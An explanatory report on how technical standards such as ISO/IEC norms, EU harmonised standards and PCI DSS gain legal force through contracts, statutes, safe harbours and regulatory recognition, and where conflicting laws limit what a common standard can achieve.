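# Can technical standards create interoperability when the laws beneath them disagree?

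## What does it mean for laws to disagree, and what can a standard do about it?

Companies that operate in several countries, or in several states of one country, must obey the law of each place, and those laws often require different things. Technical standards are a common proposal for easing this difficulty. A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods, such as the pressure a water pipe must withstand or the steps a company should take to protect its customers' data. Following one is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. Sometimes a company can satisfy every law by following a single standard everywhere, but this depends on how the laws differ.

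### Standards, and the proof that someone follows them

A standards body writes standards by an agreed procedure. The best-known worldwide are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national bodies, which take part in drafting through technical committees. CEN and CENELEC do similar work in Europe, and none of these bodies can pass a law.

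The World Trade Organization's 1994 *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a "standard" as a document from a recognised body with which compliance is voluntary, and a "technical regulation" as a document with which compliance is mandatory. The same requirement for a pipe can appear in both. A manufacturer that ignores the regulation breaks the law, while one that ignores only the standard may lose customers. The treaty covers products but not services, so a company that processes payments or stores personal data can use these definitions but cannot rely on the treaty's obligations.

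How a requirement is written matters as much as who writes it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a water pipe as an example. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a test for it, and lets the maker choose the material. A design standard might require copper of a given thickness and diameter, which rules out stainless steel even if it can withstand the pressure. Two countries with different performance rules can usually buy the same pipe if it is strong enough, but a country that requires copper and one that requires steel cannot.

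Conformity assessment is checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard or a law. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines the field's vocabulary, distinguishes three kinds of assessor. The maker can check its own product and issue a declaration. A buyer, or a regulator acting for users, can check it. An independent body with no stake as maker or user can also check it, and a written assurance from such a body is called a certification. In accreditation, another body examines the certifiers and laboratories and attests to their competence.

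A certificate covers only the requirements in the standard behind it. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot can pass and still be dangerous if the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. The authority that receives a certificate decides whether it has any legal effect.

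### Two meanings of interoperability

Engineers call machines interoperable when they can exchange data and use it. Standards have a long record of producing this technical interoperability. Email, for example, works between strangers' computers because both follow the same protocols. Lawyers use "legal interoperability" to mean that the authorities under two or more laws accept the same practice and the same evidence for it, even though the laws remain different.

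Technical interoperability does not create legal interoperability. Gasser and Palfrey (2011), in *Fostering innovation and trade in the global information society*, recall the French case against Yahoo!, an American internet company whose auction site carried Nazi memorabilia. The site worked in France, but French law prohibits the display of such objects and American law does not. Two French associations sued in 2000, and the French courts ordered Yahoo! to block the auctions for users in France. A data standard could not have resolved the conflict, because the data was already reaching those users as intended.

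### Five ways in which laws differ

Some laws have the same aim and differ only in format or vocabulary. For example, two regulators may both ask for a report after a security breach, but on forms with different fields and different words for the same event. Standards work best in these cases because neither government gives up anything it cares about by adopting a common form. ISO and IEC wrote their conformity assessment vocabulary partly to help policy makers who work on trade rules and treaties. But a difference in wording sometimes hides a difference in substance, as when two definitions of "personal data" cover different information.

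Differences of level concern how strict a rule is, or how fast someone must act. If one law allows 72 hours for the breach report and another allows 24, a company that always reports within 24 hours meets both, and a standard can specify that limit. But this spreads the stricter country's choice to places that chose a milder rule. Such differences are policy choices rather than errors for experts to correct. The preamble of the WTO agreement leaves each country to protect health, safety and the environment at the level it considers appropriate, as long as this is not disguised protectionism. The agreement also requires governments to base their regulations on international standards, except where a standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to their objective.

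Laws can also disagree about scope, meaning whom they cover and with what exceptions. One law may cover every company that holds customer records and another only those above a certain size. A company can apply a standard to everything it does so that it need not work out which activities are covered, but the standard cannot change what the law covers. Even binding legislation struggles to remove such differences. Gasser and Palfrey note that the EU's Copyright Directive aligned the scope and duration of copyright protection across member states but failed to align the limitations and exceptions.

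Laws may also require the same conduct but different proof of it. American rules on children's products call for independent third-party testing. Carnahan and Phelps explain that a supplier's own declaration is usually chosen when a faulty product would do little harm, when suitable penalties exist for selling one, or when there are ways to pull it from the market. Two countries may judge the same product differently on those points, so it could need a laboratory report in one and a signed declaration in the other. The laboratory report may serve for both if the regulator who wanted the declaration accepts it.

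Two laws contradict each other outright when no single practice is lawful under both, which is rarer than people tend to suppose. The Yahoo! case was not an outright contradiction. American law allowed the auctions but did not require them, so the company could have complied with both laws by ending the auctions worldwide. That would have meant giving up a lawful business at home, which explains the lawsuit.

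### A worked example

Three invented laws on record-keeping show the difference precisely. Let *t* be the number of years a company keeps certain records. Law A requires companies to keep them for at least five years (*t* ≥ 5), law B requires at least three years (*t* ≥ 3), and law C requires companies to delete them after four years (*t* ≤ 4).

| Laws that apply to the record | Retention periods that satisfy all of them |
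|---|---|
| A and B | five years or more |
| B and C | three to four years |
| A and C | none |
| A, B and C | none |

A and B disagree about level, and a standard can deal with that. If it specifies five years, which satisfies both laws, a company can train its staff and set its software once. But a company that is also subject to C would breach C by following the same standard. Better drafting could not fix this, because no figure satisfies all three laws.

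No single retention period satisfies both A and C. A committee can always write instead that companies shall keep records for as long as the applicable law requires. Everyone can agree to that, but a company that follows it still needs two practices. This works if each record falls under only one law, because the company can sort its archive by country, keep some files for five years and delete the rest after four. Sorting fails when both laws apply to the same file, for example because a customer living under C bought something from a branch under A. Only a change in the law, or in how an authority applies it, can then resolve the conflict. C's legislature could make an exception for records that a foreign law requires a company to keep, or A's could reduce its requirement to four years.

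Laws can be compatible in every pair and still conflict as a group. For example, if one country approves encryption methods X and Y, another Y and Z, and a third X and Z, then any two countries share a method but no method is lawful in all three. Retention periods cannot conflict this way, because each law allows a single range of time, and if every two ranges overlap, some period falls within all of them. Real laws regulate many things at once, so a standard that bridges each pair of countries may still fail for the group.

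### Two tests

Two questions help sort cases of this kind. Pairing them is this report's way of organizing the cases, not a legal doctrine.

*Joint compliance* is possible when at least one practice satisfies all the laws. A standard can describe such a practice if one exists, but it cannot create one.

*Recognition* concerns whether each authority accepts the same proof. The older ISO and IEC vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps reproduce distinguishes acknowledging that another body's result is valid from using that result. Companies need regulators to use the result, because no one saves money when a regulator acknowledges a foreign audit as valid but still orders a new one.

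A case can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a company might comply with both law A and law B by keeping everything for five years. An accredited auditor from A's country inspects the archive and certifies the practice. A's regulator accepts the certificate, but B's regulator accepts reports only from auditors on its own list, so the company pays a second auditor to inspect the same archive and reach the same conclusion.

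A similar arrangement exists inside the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, relies on private laboratories to test products for use at work. According to Carnahan and Phelps, these laboratories must meet two international standards for laboratories and certifiers, follow OSHA's own policies, and undergo continuing evaluation by OSHA. A laboratory that meets both international standards has met much of what OSHA requires but still needs its approval.

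B's regulator cannot discipline a foreign auditor and may know little about how the auditor was accredited, so it need not be acting out of protectionism. The WTO agreement requires members to accept each other's conformity assessment results "whenever possible", but only where they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives an assurance equivalent to their own. It recognizes that members may first need to consult about whether the foreign bodies are competent and will stay so, and it names accreditation against international guides as an indication of competence. A common standard for auditors thus gives B's regulator a reason to accept a foreign auditor's results, but the decision remains with the regulator, or with governments that negotiate an agreement.

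The reverse can also happen. Suppose A's and C's regulators trust the same auditor and accept the same report, which accurately states that the company deletes its records after four years. That is proof of compliance in C's country but of a breach in A's, so the regulators' recognition of the report leaves the company no better off.

Earlier writers have mostly treated legal interoperability as a matter of degree. Gasser and Palfrey describe it as the "working-together among legal norms", either between countries or between federal and state law in one country, and place it on a continuum from roughly harmonised rules to identical ones. Rolf Weber, a scholar of internet governance, discussed it in *Legal Interoperability as a Tool for Combatting Fragmentation*, a 2014 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. *Framework Interoperability*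 (Sabbah, 2024) summarises Weber's argument that legal interoperability can balance the internet's need for global integration against countries' wish to regulate for themselves, and that it has technical, semantic, organisational and legal components. Sabbah adds, citing the negotiations over a UN cybercrime treaty, that closer alignment may not be possible at all between some countries.

Gasser and Palfrey also observe that rules which match on paper can differ in practice. Countries that signed the same copyright treaties wrote them into national law differently, and courts then interpreted those national laws differently. The same could happen to the company that keeps its records for five years to satisfy A and B. Suppose it counts from the day it creates a record, and a court in A's country then rules that the five years run from the day the customer closes the account. If the company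 created a record in 2020 and the customer closed the account in 2023, the company would delete the record in 2025, but the law as the court now reads it would require keeping it until 2028.

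## How does a voluntary standard acquire legal force?

A standards committee can recommend that companies keep their records for five years, but companies are free to ignore it. The recommendation acquires legal force only when someone with power over a company refers to it, such as a customer in a contract, a legislature in a statute or a regulator deciding what evidence to accept. The legal effect depends on the route and usually extends only as far as that party's power.

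### Contracts

When a supplier agrees by contract to meet a named standard, the buyer can sue if the goods fall short. Suppliers accept such terms to win business they might otherwise lose. No government has to approve the contract, so a large buyer can impose one standard on suppliers in fifty countries. But a contract binds only its parties and does not release them from any law.

Even when a contract requires goods to meet a standard, the standard can settle little between the parties. In one Irish dispute, James Elliott Construction bought crushed stone from Irish Asphalt to lay beneath a youth centre in Dublin, under a contract that required the stone to meet the Irish version of a European standard. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the standard's test methods did not bind the Irish courts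 in deciding whether the supplier had kept its contract. Irish courts could also find the stone unfit under ordinary sales law even if it met the standard.

### Incorporation by reference

A legislature or agency can make a standard compulsory for everyone a law covers by naming the standard in that law. Lawmakers then don't have to draft the technical detail themselves, but they do have to choose between naming a fixed edition and naming whatever edition is current.

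When a law cites a fixed edition of a standard, its requirements are clear, but the edition can become outdated. The 2018 International Building Code, a model code that many American states and cities adopt as law, refers to standards by ASTM International, a private standards body. *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), a U.S. Copyright Office paper on a lawsuit over ten of these standards, reports that ASTM has since updated nine of them. A builder must follow the old editions wherever the 2018 code is still in force, while a neighbouring state with a later code may require the new ones, so two laws can cite the same standard but have different requirements.

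Laws that refer to whichever version of a standard is current stay consistent with each other as the standard changes, but they let a private committee change what the law requires. Nevada did this when it required merchants to follow the current version of the payment card industry's security standard. Courts in several American states have rejected such clauses because legislatures may not delegate their power to private bodies, and US federal agencies may incorporate only a specific edition of a standard.

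### Safe harbours

A safe harbour rewards companies for following a standard without requiring them to. Ohio enacted one in 2018. Under Chapter 1354 of the Ohio Revised Code, a company that suffers a data breach has a defence in court if it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The programme must also suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

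The legislature did not pick a single winner. *Section 1354.03* of the Ohio Revised Code lists several frameworks and accepts the current version of any of them or a combination. They include:

- the Cybersecurity Framework and two more detailed sets of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit;
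- the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information security standards.

The payment card standard counts if the company combines it with another listed framework. Companies covered by certain federal laws, such as the health privacy rules, can rely on compliance with those laws. When a standards body revises a framework, companies have a year to comply with the new version.

The safe harbour is limited. The IAPP's *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, an analysis by a professional association for privacy specialists, explains that the defence applies only to tort claims, such as negligence, that allege a failure to use reasonable security. It does not cover claims for breach of contract or under a statute. The claim must also arise under Ohio law or be brought in Ohio courts. Victims of a data breach commonly plead negligence, breach of contract and violation of consumer statutes in the same suit, so a company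 could defeat the negligence claim and still have to fight the others.

The company also has to prove its defence, and whether it "reasonably conforms" is open to dispute. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, for example, has no certification scheme, so the company has no certificate to show the judge. It would probably need documents and expert witnesses, so the defence will rarely end a case at the start, when that would save the most money. The defence may still help the company in settlement talks.

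Other states have copied the idea, some with a different reward. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021 and Iowa followed in 2023. Connecticut's 2021 law instead protects conforming companies from punitive damages, the extra sum a court can add to punish a defendant. Texas did much the same in 2025, but only for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with lighter requirements for the smallest. Florida's governor vetoed a related bill in 2024.

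A company that follows the ISO/IEC standards can therefore use one security programme to seek protection in several states. This is a modest form of legal interoperability, and it required no agreement between the states. But each legislature had to name the standards separately, and the same programme gives the company a full defence to some claims in Ohio but only a limit on damages in Connecticut.

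### The European presumption of conformity

The European Union uses a stronger incentive. Since 1985, many of its product laws have stated only the "essential requirements", such as that a toy must not choke a child, and left the technical detail to standards. A company may ignore those standards, but it must then show in some other way that its product meets the law. The European Commission explained how a standard gains this status in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its example was its work on standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

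1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of three recognised bodies: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. For the AI Act it sent CEN and CENELEC a request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025, covering the requirements for high-risk systems.
2. A technical committee drafts the standard. Commission officials attend and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not write the text. CEN and CENELEC report to the Commission on the AI request every six months.
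3. The Commission checks the finished standard against both the law and its own request.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The presumption of conformity begins here, so a finished standard that the Commission has not cited does not provide it.
5. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

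An annex at the back of the standard, which CEN calls Annex ZA and CENELEC calls Annex ZZ, shows how far the presumption reaches. Its table matches clauses of the standard to articles or requirements of the law. If a law has six requirements and the annex lists clauses for four, a company that follows the whole standard is presumed to meet those four and must prove by its own means that it meets the other two. The annex names a particular EU law, so the same clauses create no presumption under a different EU law or a foreign one.

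National members of CEN and CENELEC must publish each European standard as their own and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A manufacturer thus gets one text with the same legal effect across the EU. This works because the EU already has shared legislation behind the standard and an institution that can decide the standard's legal effect for every member state.

The process can also stall because the European Commission may not rewrite a standard's technical content. If a standard falls short, the Commission can only refuse to cite it, cite it with restrictions or wait for another draft. The Commission admits that when it relied on outside consultants, faults that prevented citation often emerged late. For AI standards it uses its own staff, and a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, wants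 a permanent assessment team to replace the consultants (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*).

Slow development is another weakness. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a standardisation law that it estimates would cut average development time from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The law would set clearer deadlines and let interim documents support conformity until the full standard is finished. It would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", technical rules it adopts itself if no suitable harmonised standard exists. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to examine the proposal.

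### Recognition by a regulator

If a regulator recognises a company's certificate or test report, the company avoids a second inspection. The regulator can still attach conditions, ask for more evidence or withdraw its recognition.

For many riskier products, EU law requires a check by a "notified body", an independent assessor that a member state has designated. A laboratory in Osaka could test a machine against the same European standard, with the same equipment and results, but without an agreement between the EU and Japan it could not issue the certificate that EU law requires. The manufacturer would have to go to a notified body, which might use the laboratory's data but would be responsible for the conclusion.

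### The trade rule that favours common standards

All of these routes work better across borders if governments choose the same standard. Article 2.4 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade pushes them to do so by requiring them to base technical regulations on international standards that exist or are about to be completed. The article makes an exception for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for reasons such as climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 2.5 adds an incentive similar to the European one. If a government regulates for a recognised aim such as health or safety and follows the international standard, other members must presume that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise.

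The leading case arose from a 1989 EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for products made from *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly around Europe. Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, had adopted a standard in 1978 that allowed sellers to call such fish "X sardines", where X was a country, a region, the species or its common name. The name "Peruvian sardines" therefore followed the international standard but broke European law. Peruvian exporters could have complied with both by leaving the word "sardines" off the tin, but they would have lost the name under which people buy the product.

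Peru brought a complaint in 2001, and the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled in Peru's favor in September 2002. The European side argued that the 1989 regulation predated the WTO agreement, but the judges held that the duty to use international standards as a basis for regulations covers existing regulations that remain in force. They also held that the duty applies whether or not Codex adopted the standard by consensus, and that a regulation that contradicts a standard cannot have used it as a basis.

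The remaining issue was the exception for standards that are "ineffective" or "inappropriate". The European side said that consumers in most member states understood "sardines" to mean only the European species, so the Codex rule would mislead them. The Appellate Body interpreted "ineffective" as unable to accomplish the regulation's aim and "inappropriate" as unsuitable for it. It required Peru to show that the standard was neither, and accepted that Peru had done so. The evidence did not establish that consumers understood the term so narrowly, and the Codex rule already guarded against confusion by requiring the extra word. The EU changed its regulation in 2003 to allow "sardines" together with the species' scientific name.

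The Codex standard had existed for more than twenty years by then without opening the European market. Changing the law took a treaty obligation, a complaint by a government and a ruling. The ruling left governments free to set a higher level of protection than a standard provides if they can defend their aim. That could be easier when the aim is privacy or public safety than it was in the dispute over fish, though Article 2.4 covers only products.

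Later practice has weakened the rule further. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body declined to treat a multinational scheme as an international standard because the body that ran it was not open to every WTO member. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing.

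### Who writes the rules, and who can read them?

When a law relies on a standard, people outside the standards committee may object that unelected experts decided what the law requires, and that the public must buy the document to read it. Courts have so far done much more about access to standards than about who writes them.

The Court of Justice held in the Irish stone case that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, because the Commission requests and monitors the work and citation gives the standard legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, relied on this ruling in a 2025 complaint about the AI Act standards. It argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting committee, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes. The Commission accepted that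 it must monitor drafting in detail and check the results, but said that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. Its officials had told the group that they held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*). Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about the drafting (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's October proposal goes some way towards this. It would require standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to the Greek open-source organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ (*Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012*, 2026).

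In 2018, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards supporting EU rules on toys and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so people need to be able to read them to know their rights and check whether products comply, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

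The judges did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC emphasised this in their reply, which appears in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). They also welcomed the Court's refusal to follow its adviser, who had proposed excluding the standards from copyright protection. The Commission now releases the texts through a portal that requires a login, but access still has gaps. The European Commission (2025) told one applicant that it held only the English cover and foreword of a standard on environmental labels.

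American courts have reached a similar result through copyright law. ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that laws incorporate. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that this non-commercial posting was "fair use", a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In April 2026 another appeals court extended the reasoning to a company, UpCodes, which posts building codes online. According to LawNext's *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely fair use* (2026), the judges saw a difference of purpose, because ASTM publishes standards to inform industry of the best current practice, while UpCodes posts the older editions that remain law. The court upheld a refusal to order the texts offline before trial, so it ruled only on who is likely to win.

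Copyright owners dispute the reasoning. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused UpCodes' stated mission with what it does with the texts, which is to copy them almost word for word.

Both sets of cases raise a question of money, because many standards bodies pay for their staff and meetings partly by selling the documents. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that lawyers for the two groups in the European case predicted a "full reset" of the system, since national bodies could no longer sell what the Commission must give away. The standards bodies answered that access to a document confers no right to reproduce it. Mass Law Blog, a legal commentary site, argues that the Washington judges underestimated the economic consequences, though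 those judges had noted that the standards bodies produced no economic analysis of lost sales despite years of free posting. The experts who write standards are mostly paid by their employers, so losing sales income would threaten the organising of the work more than the expertise. Public funding could replace that income, but governments would then be paying for bodies whose independence from government is part of their appeal.

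The dispute matters beyond Europe because many European standards are ISO or IEC texts with a European annex. ISO and IEC took the Commission to court in December 2024. They argue that it should have consulted them before releasing such documents and should have considered separately whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards (*Case T-631/24*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). If they lose, they may become less willing to let CEN and CENELEC adopt their texts. Europe would then have to write more standards of its own, and companies would share fewer standards with the rest of the world. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the effect of access rules on the use of international standards among the difficulties that led the Commission to propose its new law.

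## How did one card security standard come to apply under very different laws?

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have used contracts to spread one standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), around the world. A shop in Ohio, an airline in London and a hotel in Mumbai must all follow it if they take the networks' cards, although data security laws in the three places differ widely.

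### What the standard requires

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa developed the standard together. They published the first version in December 2004, and in 2006 they founded a company, the PCI Security Standards Council, to maintain it. The founders own the Council in equal shares.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has twelve main requirements. For example, companies must encrypt card numbers that they send over public networks, give access only to staff who need the data for their work, log every access and test their systems regularly. The standard covers any company that stores, processes or transmits card data, or that could affect the data's security, such as the operator of a web server that generates a payment form.

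A merchant may store card numbers if it keeps them to a minimum and makes them unreadable, for instance by encryption. After the bank authorises a payment, the merchant may not keep the card's security code, PIN or full magnetic-stripe data, even encrypted, because a thief could use them to copy the card. In *Minnesota's PCI Law*, Graves (2008) contrasts such rules with American federal regulations for banks and health care, which require "appropriate" or "reasonable" safeguards. An assessor anywhere can check whether a database contains security codes without first deciding what "appropriate" means.

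The Council presents the standard as a minimum that laws may add to, and where the two conflict, the law prevails. The current edition, version 4.0.1 of June 2024, clarified the 2022 text without adding or removing requirements. The Council sought comments until 20 July 2026 on whether to revise it (PCI Security Standards Council, *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions*, 2026).

### The chain of contracts

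A card payment usually involves two banks. The issuing bank supplied the customer's card, and the acquiring bank collects the money for the merchant. Both have contracts with the card network, and the merchant has a contract with its acquiring bank.

The Council does not enforce its standard. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report E2SHB 1149* (2010) explains that each network sets its own contract terms and penalties. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, banks are responsible for the compliance of their merchants and of the merchants' service providers. If a merchant falls short, Visa can charge the bank, which must pay and must not claim that Visa imposed the charge on the merchant. Graves reports that the bank usually recovers the money from the merchant under their contract. Visa may waive the charge after a data breach if a forensic investigation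 finds no evidence that the merchant was out of compliance before or during the breach.

The amount of checking depends on the merchant's size. Under Mastercard's *SPME Manual*, a merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year must undergo an annual assessment with a formal report. The assessor can come from an outside firm approved by the Council or be a member of the merchant's own staff whom the Council has certified. Merchants with between one and six million transactions complete an annual questionnaire, and those using any of three of its versions must also engage an assessor. The smallest merchants must also follow the standard, but Mastercard does not require them to prove that they do.

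Legislatures did not have to coordinate, because a shop can usually follow the standard without breaking local law. Few laws, if any, require a shop to keep security codes or leave card numbers unencrypted. When a Mastercard rule does conflict with local law, Mastercard excuses a bank from the rule only as far as compliance would break that law. The bank must promptly explain the conflict in writing, and Mastercard can approve a local alternative.

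All five card networks accept assessors whom the Council has qualified, so a merchant does not need a separate auditor for each brand of card. Mastercard also lets banks, but not merchants, follow ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, instead of PCI DSS.

This arrangement depends on the networks' market power. A merchant can refuse Visa's terms only by turning away customers who pay with Visa. In an industry without such a gatekeeper, many companies might ignore an equally good standard.

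### Three states write the standard into law

The contracts did not protect everyone who lost money. Thieves exploited poor security at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American retail chain, to obtain full magnetic stripe data from customers' cards and run up millions of dollars in fraudulent charges. A Pennsylvania credit union replaced more than 20,000 affected cards it had issued, then sued BJ's and its acquiring bank for the cost, though it had no contract with either. A federal court rejected the negligence claim in 2005 because the loss was purely financial, and in 2006 it rejected the argument that the contract between BJ's and its bank was meant to benefit card issuers.

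The Minnesota Legislature's 2007 law, *Access Devices; Breach of Security*, bars businesses that accept cards in the state from keeping security codes, PIN verification data or full stripe data after authorisation. A business that breaks this rule and then suffers a breach must reimburse the issuing banks for replacing cards, closing accounts, refunding fraudulent charges and notifying customers. The legislature adapted the rule from PCI DSS without naming the standard, and it lets merchants keep data from PIN debit payments for 48 hours. A shop that deletes this debit data after a day therefore obeys Minnesota law but violates the standard.

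Nevada adopted the whole standard in 2009, effective January 2010. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Security and Privacy of Personal Information*, businesses that accept cards in the state must comply with the current version. According to Jones Day's *Nevada Imposes New Requirements for Credit Card Transactions and Data Transfers*, most of these businesses already had to comply under contracts with their banks, and the law made compliance a duty to the state as well. Since 2021, a violation has also counted as a deceptive trade practice.

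In return, Nevada protects a compliant business from damages after a breach unless the business caused it through gross negligence or intentional misconduct. InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* argues that the law's broad wording might block ordinary negligence suits as well as claims under the statute itself, but that courts would have to decide. The firm also found a drafting error. The law refers to compliance dates set by the standard or the Council, but in 2009 the individual card networks set those dates.

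Texas had considered a similar law in 2007, but the bill died in a Senate committee. Graves objected that it would have let private organisations make public law and strengthened the card networks in negotiations, since they could have made any term a legal duty by adding it to the standard. Nevada accepted that risk, and its merchants' legal duties changed without a vote in the legislature when the Council published version 4.0 in 2022.

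Washington's 2010 law uses the standard only as a defence. The Washington State Legislature's *Liability of processors, businesses, and vendors* covers payment processors, and businesses that handle more than six million card transactions a year and sell to state residents. A processor or business that causes a breach by failing to take reasonable care must reimburse issuing banks for replacing residents' cards. It owes nothing under this law if the stolen data was encrypted or if the company had passed an annual PCI DSS assessment within the year before the breach. The legislature's staff summary wrongly says that a business needs both encryption and certification.

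| | Minnesota | Nevada | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Do not keep three kinds of card data | Follow the whole current standard | Take reasonable care of card data |
| Who can gain | Issuing banks, which recover their costs | Compliant businesses, which avoid damages | Issuing banks, but not against a firm with encrypted data or a recent assessment |
| Effect of a passed assessment | None in the statute | Evidence of compliance at most | Complete defence to the banks' claim under this law |

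### Where a certificate stopped counting

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does not treat a PCI DSS certificate as proof of good security. It accused LifeLock, which sold identity theft protection, of violating a 2010 order to safeguard customers' data. LifeLock had passed PCI DSS assessments, and one commissioner, Maureen Ohlhausen, counted them in its favor in her dissent. The majority answered that certification alone does not establish reasonable security. LifeLock paid $100 million to settle in December 2015. Part of the difficulty is that PCI DSS protects card data, while LifeLock also held Social Security numbers, whose theft can do more lasting damage.

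The FTC did use the standard that same month, when it settled a case against the hotel group Wyndham with an order based on annual PCI DSS assessments. It added its own conditions, including that the assessor certify its independence from Wyndham.

The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, takes a similar position. It advises that following PCI DSS does not necessarily satisfy data protection law. After a breach of card data, however, it considers how far the company had put the standard's measures in place, so ignoring the standard can count against the company.

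In October 2020 the regulator fined British Airways £20 million over a 2018 attack that potentially exposed the data of about 430,000 customers and staff, including the card numbers and security codes of 244,000 customers. The airline's systems had been saving card details in plain text, often with the security codes, because staff had left a testing feature on by mistake. PCI DSS forbids this, but the fine was for breaking the general duty in European data protection law to take appropriate security measures. The regulator had first proposed £183 million but reduced it after considering the airline's response and the pandemic's effect on its business.

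The following month, the regulator fined Ticketmaster's UK company £1.25 million. The company had put another company's chatbot on its payment page, and attackers altered the chatbot's code to copy customers' card details. The regulator found that Ticketmaster had failed to assess the risk of using the chatbot there and had been slow to identify the source of the fraud. PCI DSS already made companies responsible for the suppliers they used to handle payments. The general legal duty applied to the weakness at the time of the attack, but the standard's specific rules on scripts in payment pages, added in version 4.0, became mandatory only in March 2025, almost seven years later.

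Certificates also go out of date quickly. Verizon, whose assessors check many companies against the standard, wrote in 2015 that an assessment shows only that a company could demonstrate compliance "at that moment", for the sample the assessor checked. Digital Transactions, a payments trade magazine, reports that 80% of the companies in that year's Verizon study failed a check between annual assessments.

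Later results were better but uneven. According to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*, 55.4% of the organisations Verizon inspected maintained full compliance in 2016 and 52.5% in 2017. Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* cites a rate of 27.9% from Verizon's 2020 report. Verizon's 2022 report showed a recovery to 43.4%. These figures cover companies that had a formal assessment, so they are weak evidence about small shops that fill in a questionnaire or nothing at all. A company also fails this measure by missing a single control, so a low rate does not mean that most card data is unprotected. Still, in each of these years a large share of the assessed companies fell short of a standard their contracts required them to meet at all times.

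### One breach, several legal results

Suppose a retailer with ten million card transactions a year, some of them in each of the three states, passes its assessment in January. In March a software update starts saving security codes to a log file, which nobody notices, and in June thieves copy the file. The retailer has one certificate and one set of facts, but the legal results differ:

- In Minnesota it must reimburse the issuing banks, because it kept data that the law told it to delete. The January assessment is no defence.
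- In Nevada it was out of compliance when the breach happened, so it loses its shield against damages and has also committed a deceptive trade practice.
- In Washington it can defeat the banks' claim for the cost of new cards. The assessment is less than a year old, and the statute makes it "nonrevocable" for this purpose, so the banks cannot use the later failure to undo it.
- Visa can charge the acquiring bank, which will probably pass the cost on to the retailer.

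The FTC could bring its own case whatever the three states decided. The retailer could have satisfied all of these authorities by following the standard and protecting its other data equally well. Recognition was partial, since only Washington accepted the assessment itself as a defence. Washington did so regardless of whether the retailer was still compliant in June, which is decisive under both Nevada's law and Visa's rules.

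### When the laws really differ: proving who is paying

The states' laws differ mainly in how they treat proof, but laws on online payments also differ in the conduct they require. EU law requires payment providers to apply "strong customer authentication" to many online payments. The customer must supply two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The rule took effect in September 2019, and regulators allowed until the end of 2020 for online card payments to comply. American law has no such requirement. It generally limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and leaves banks and merchants to choose their own checks.

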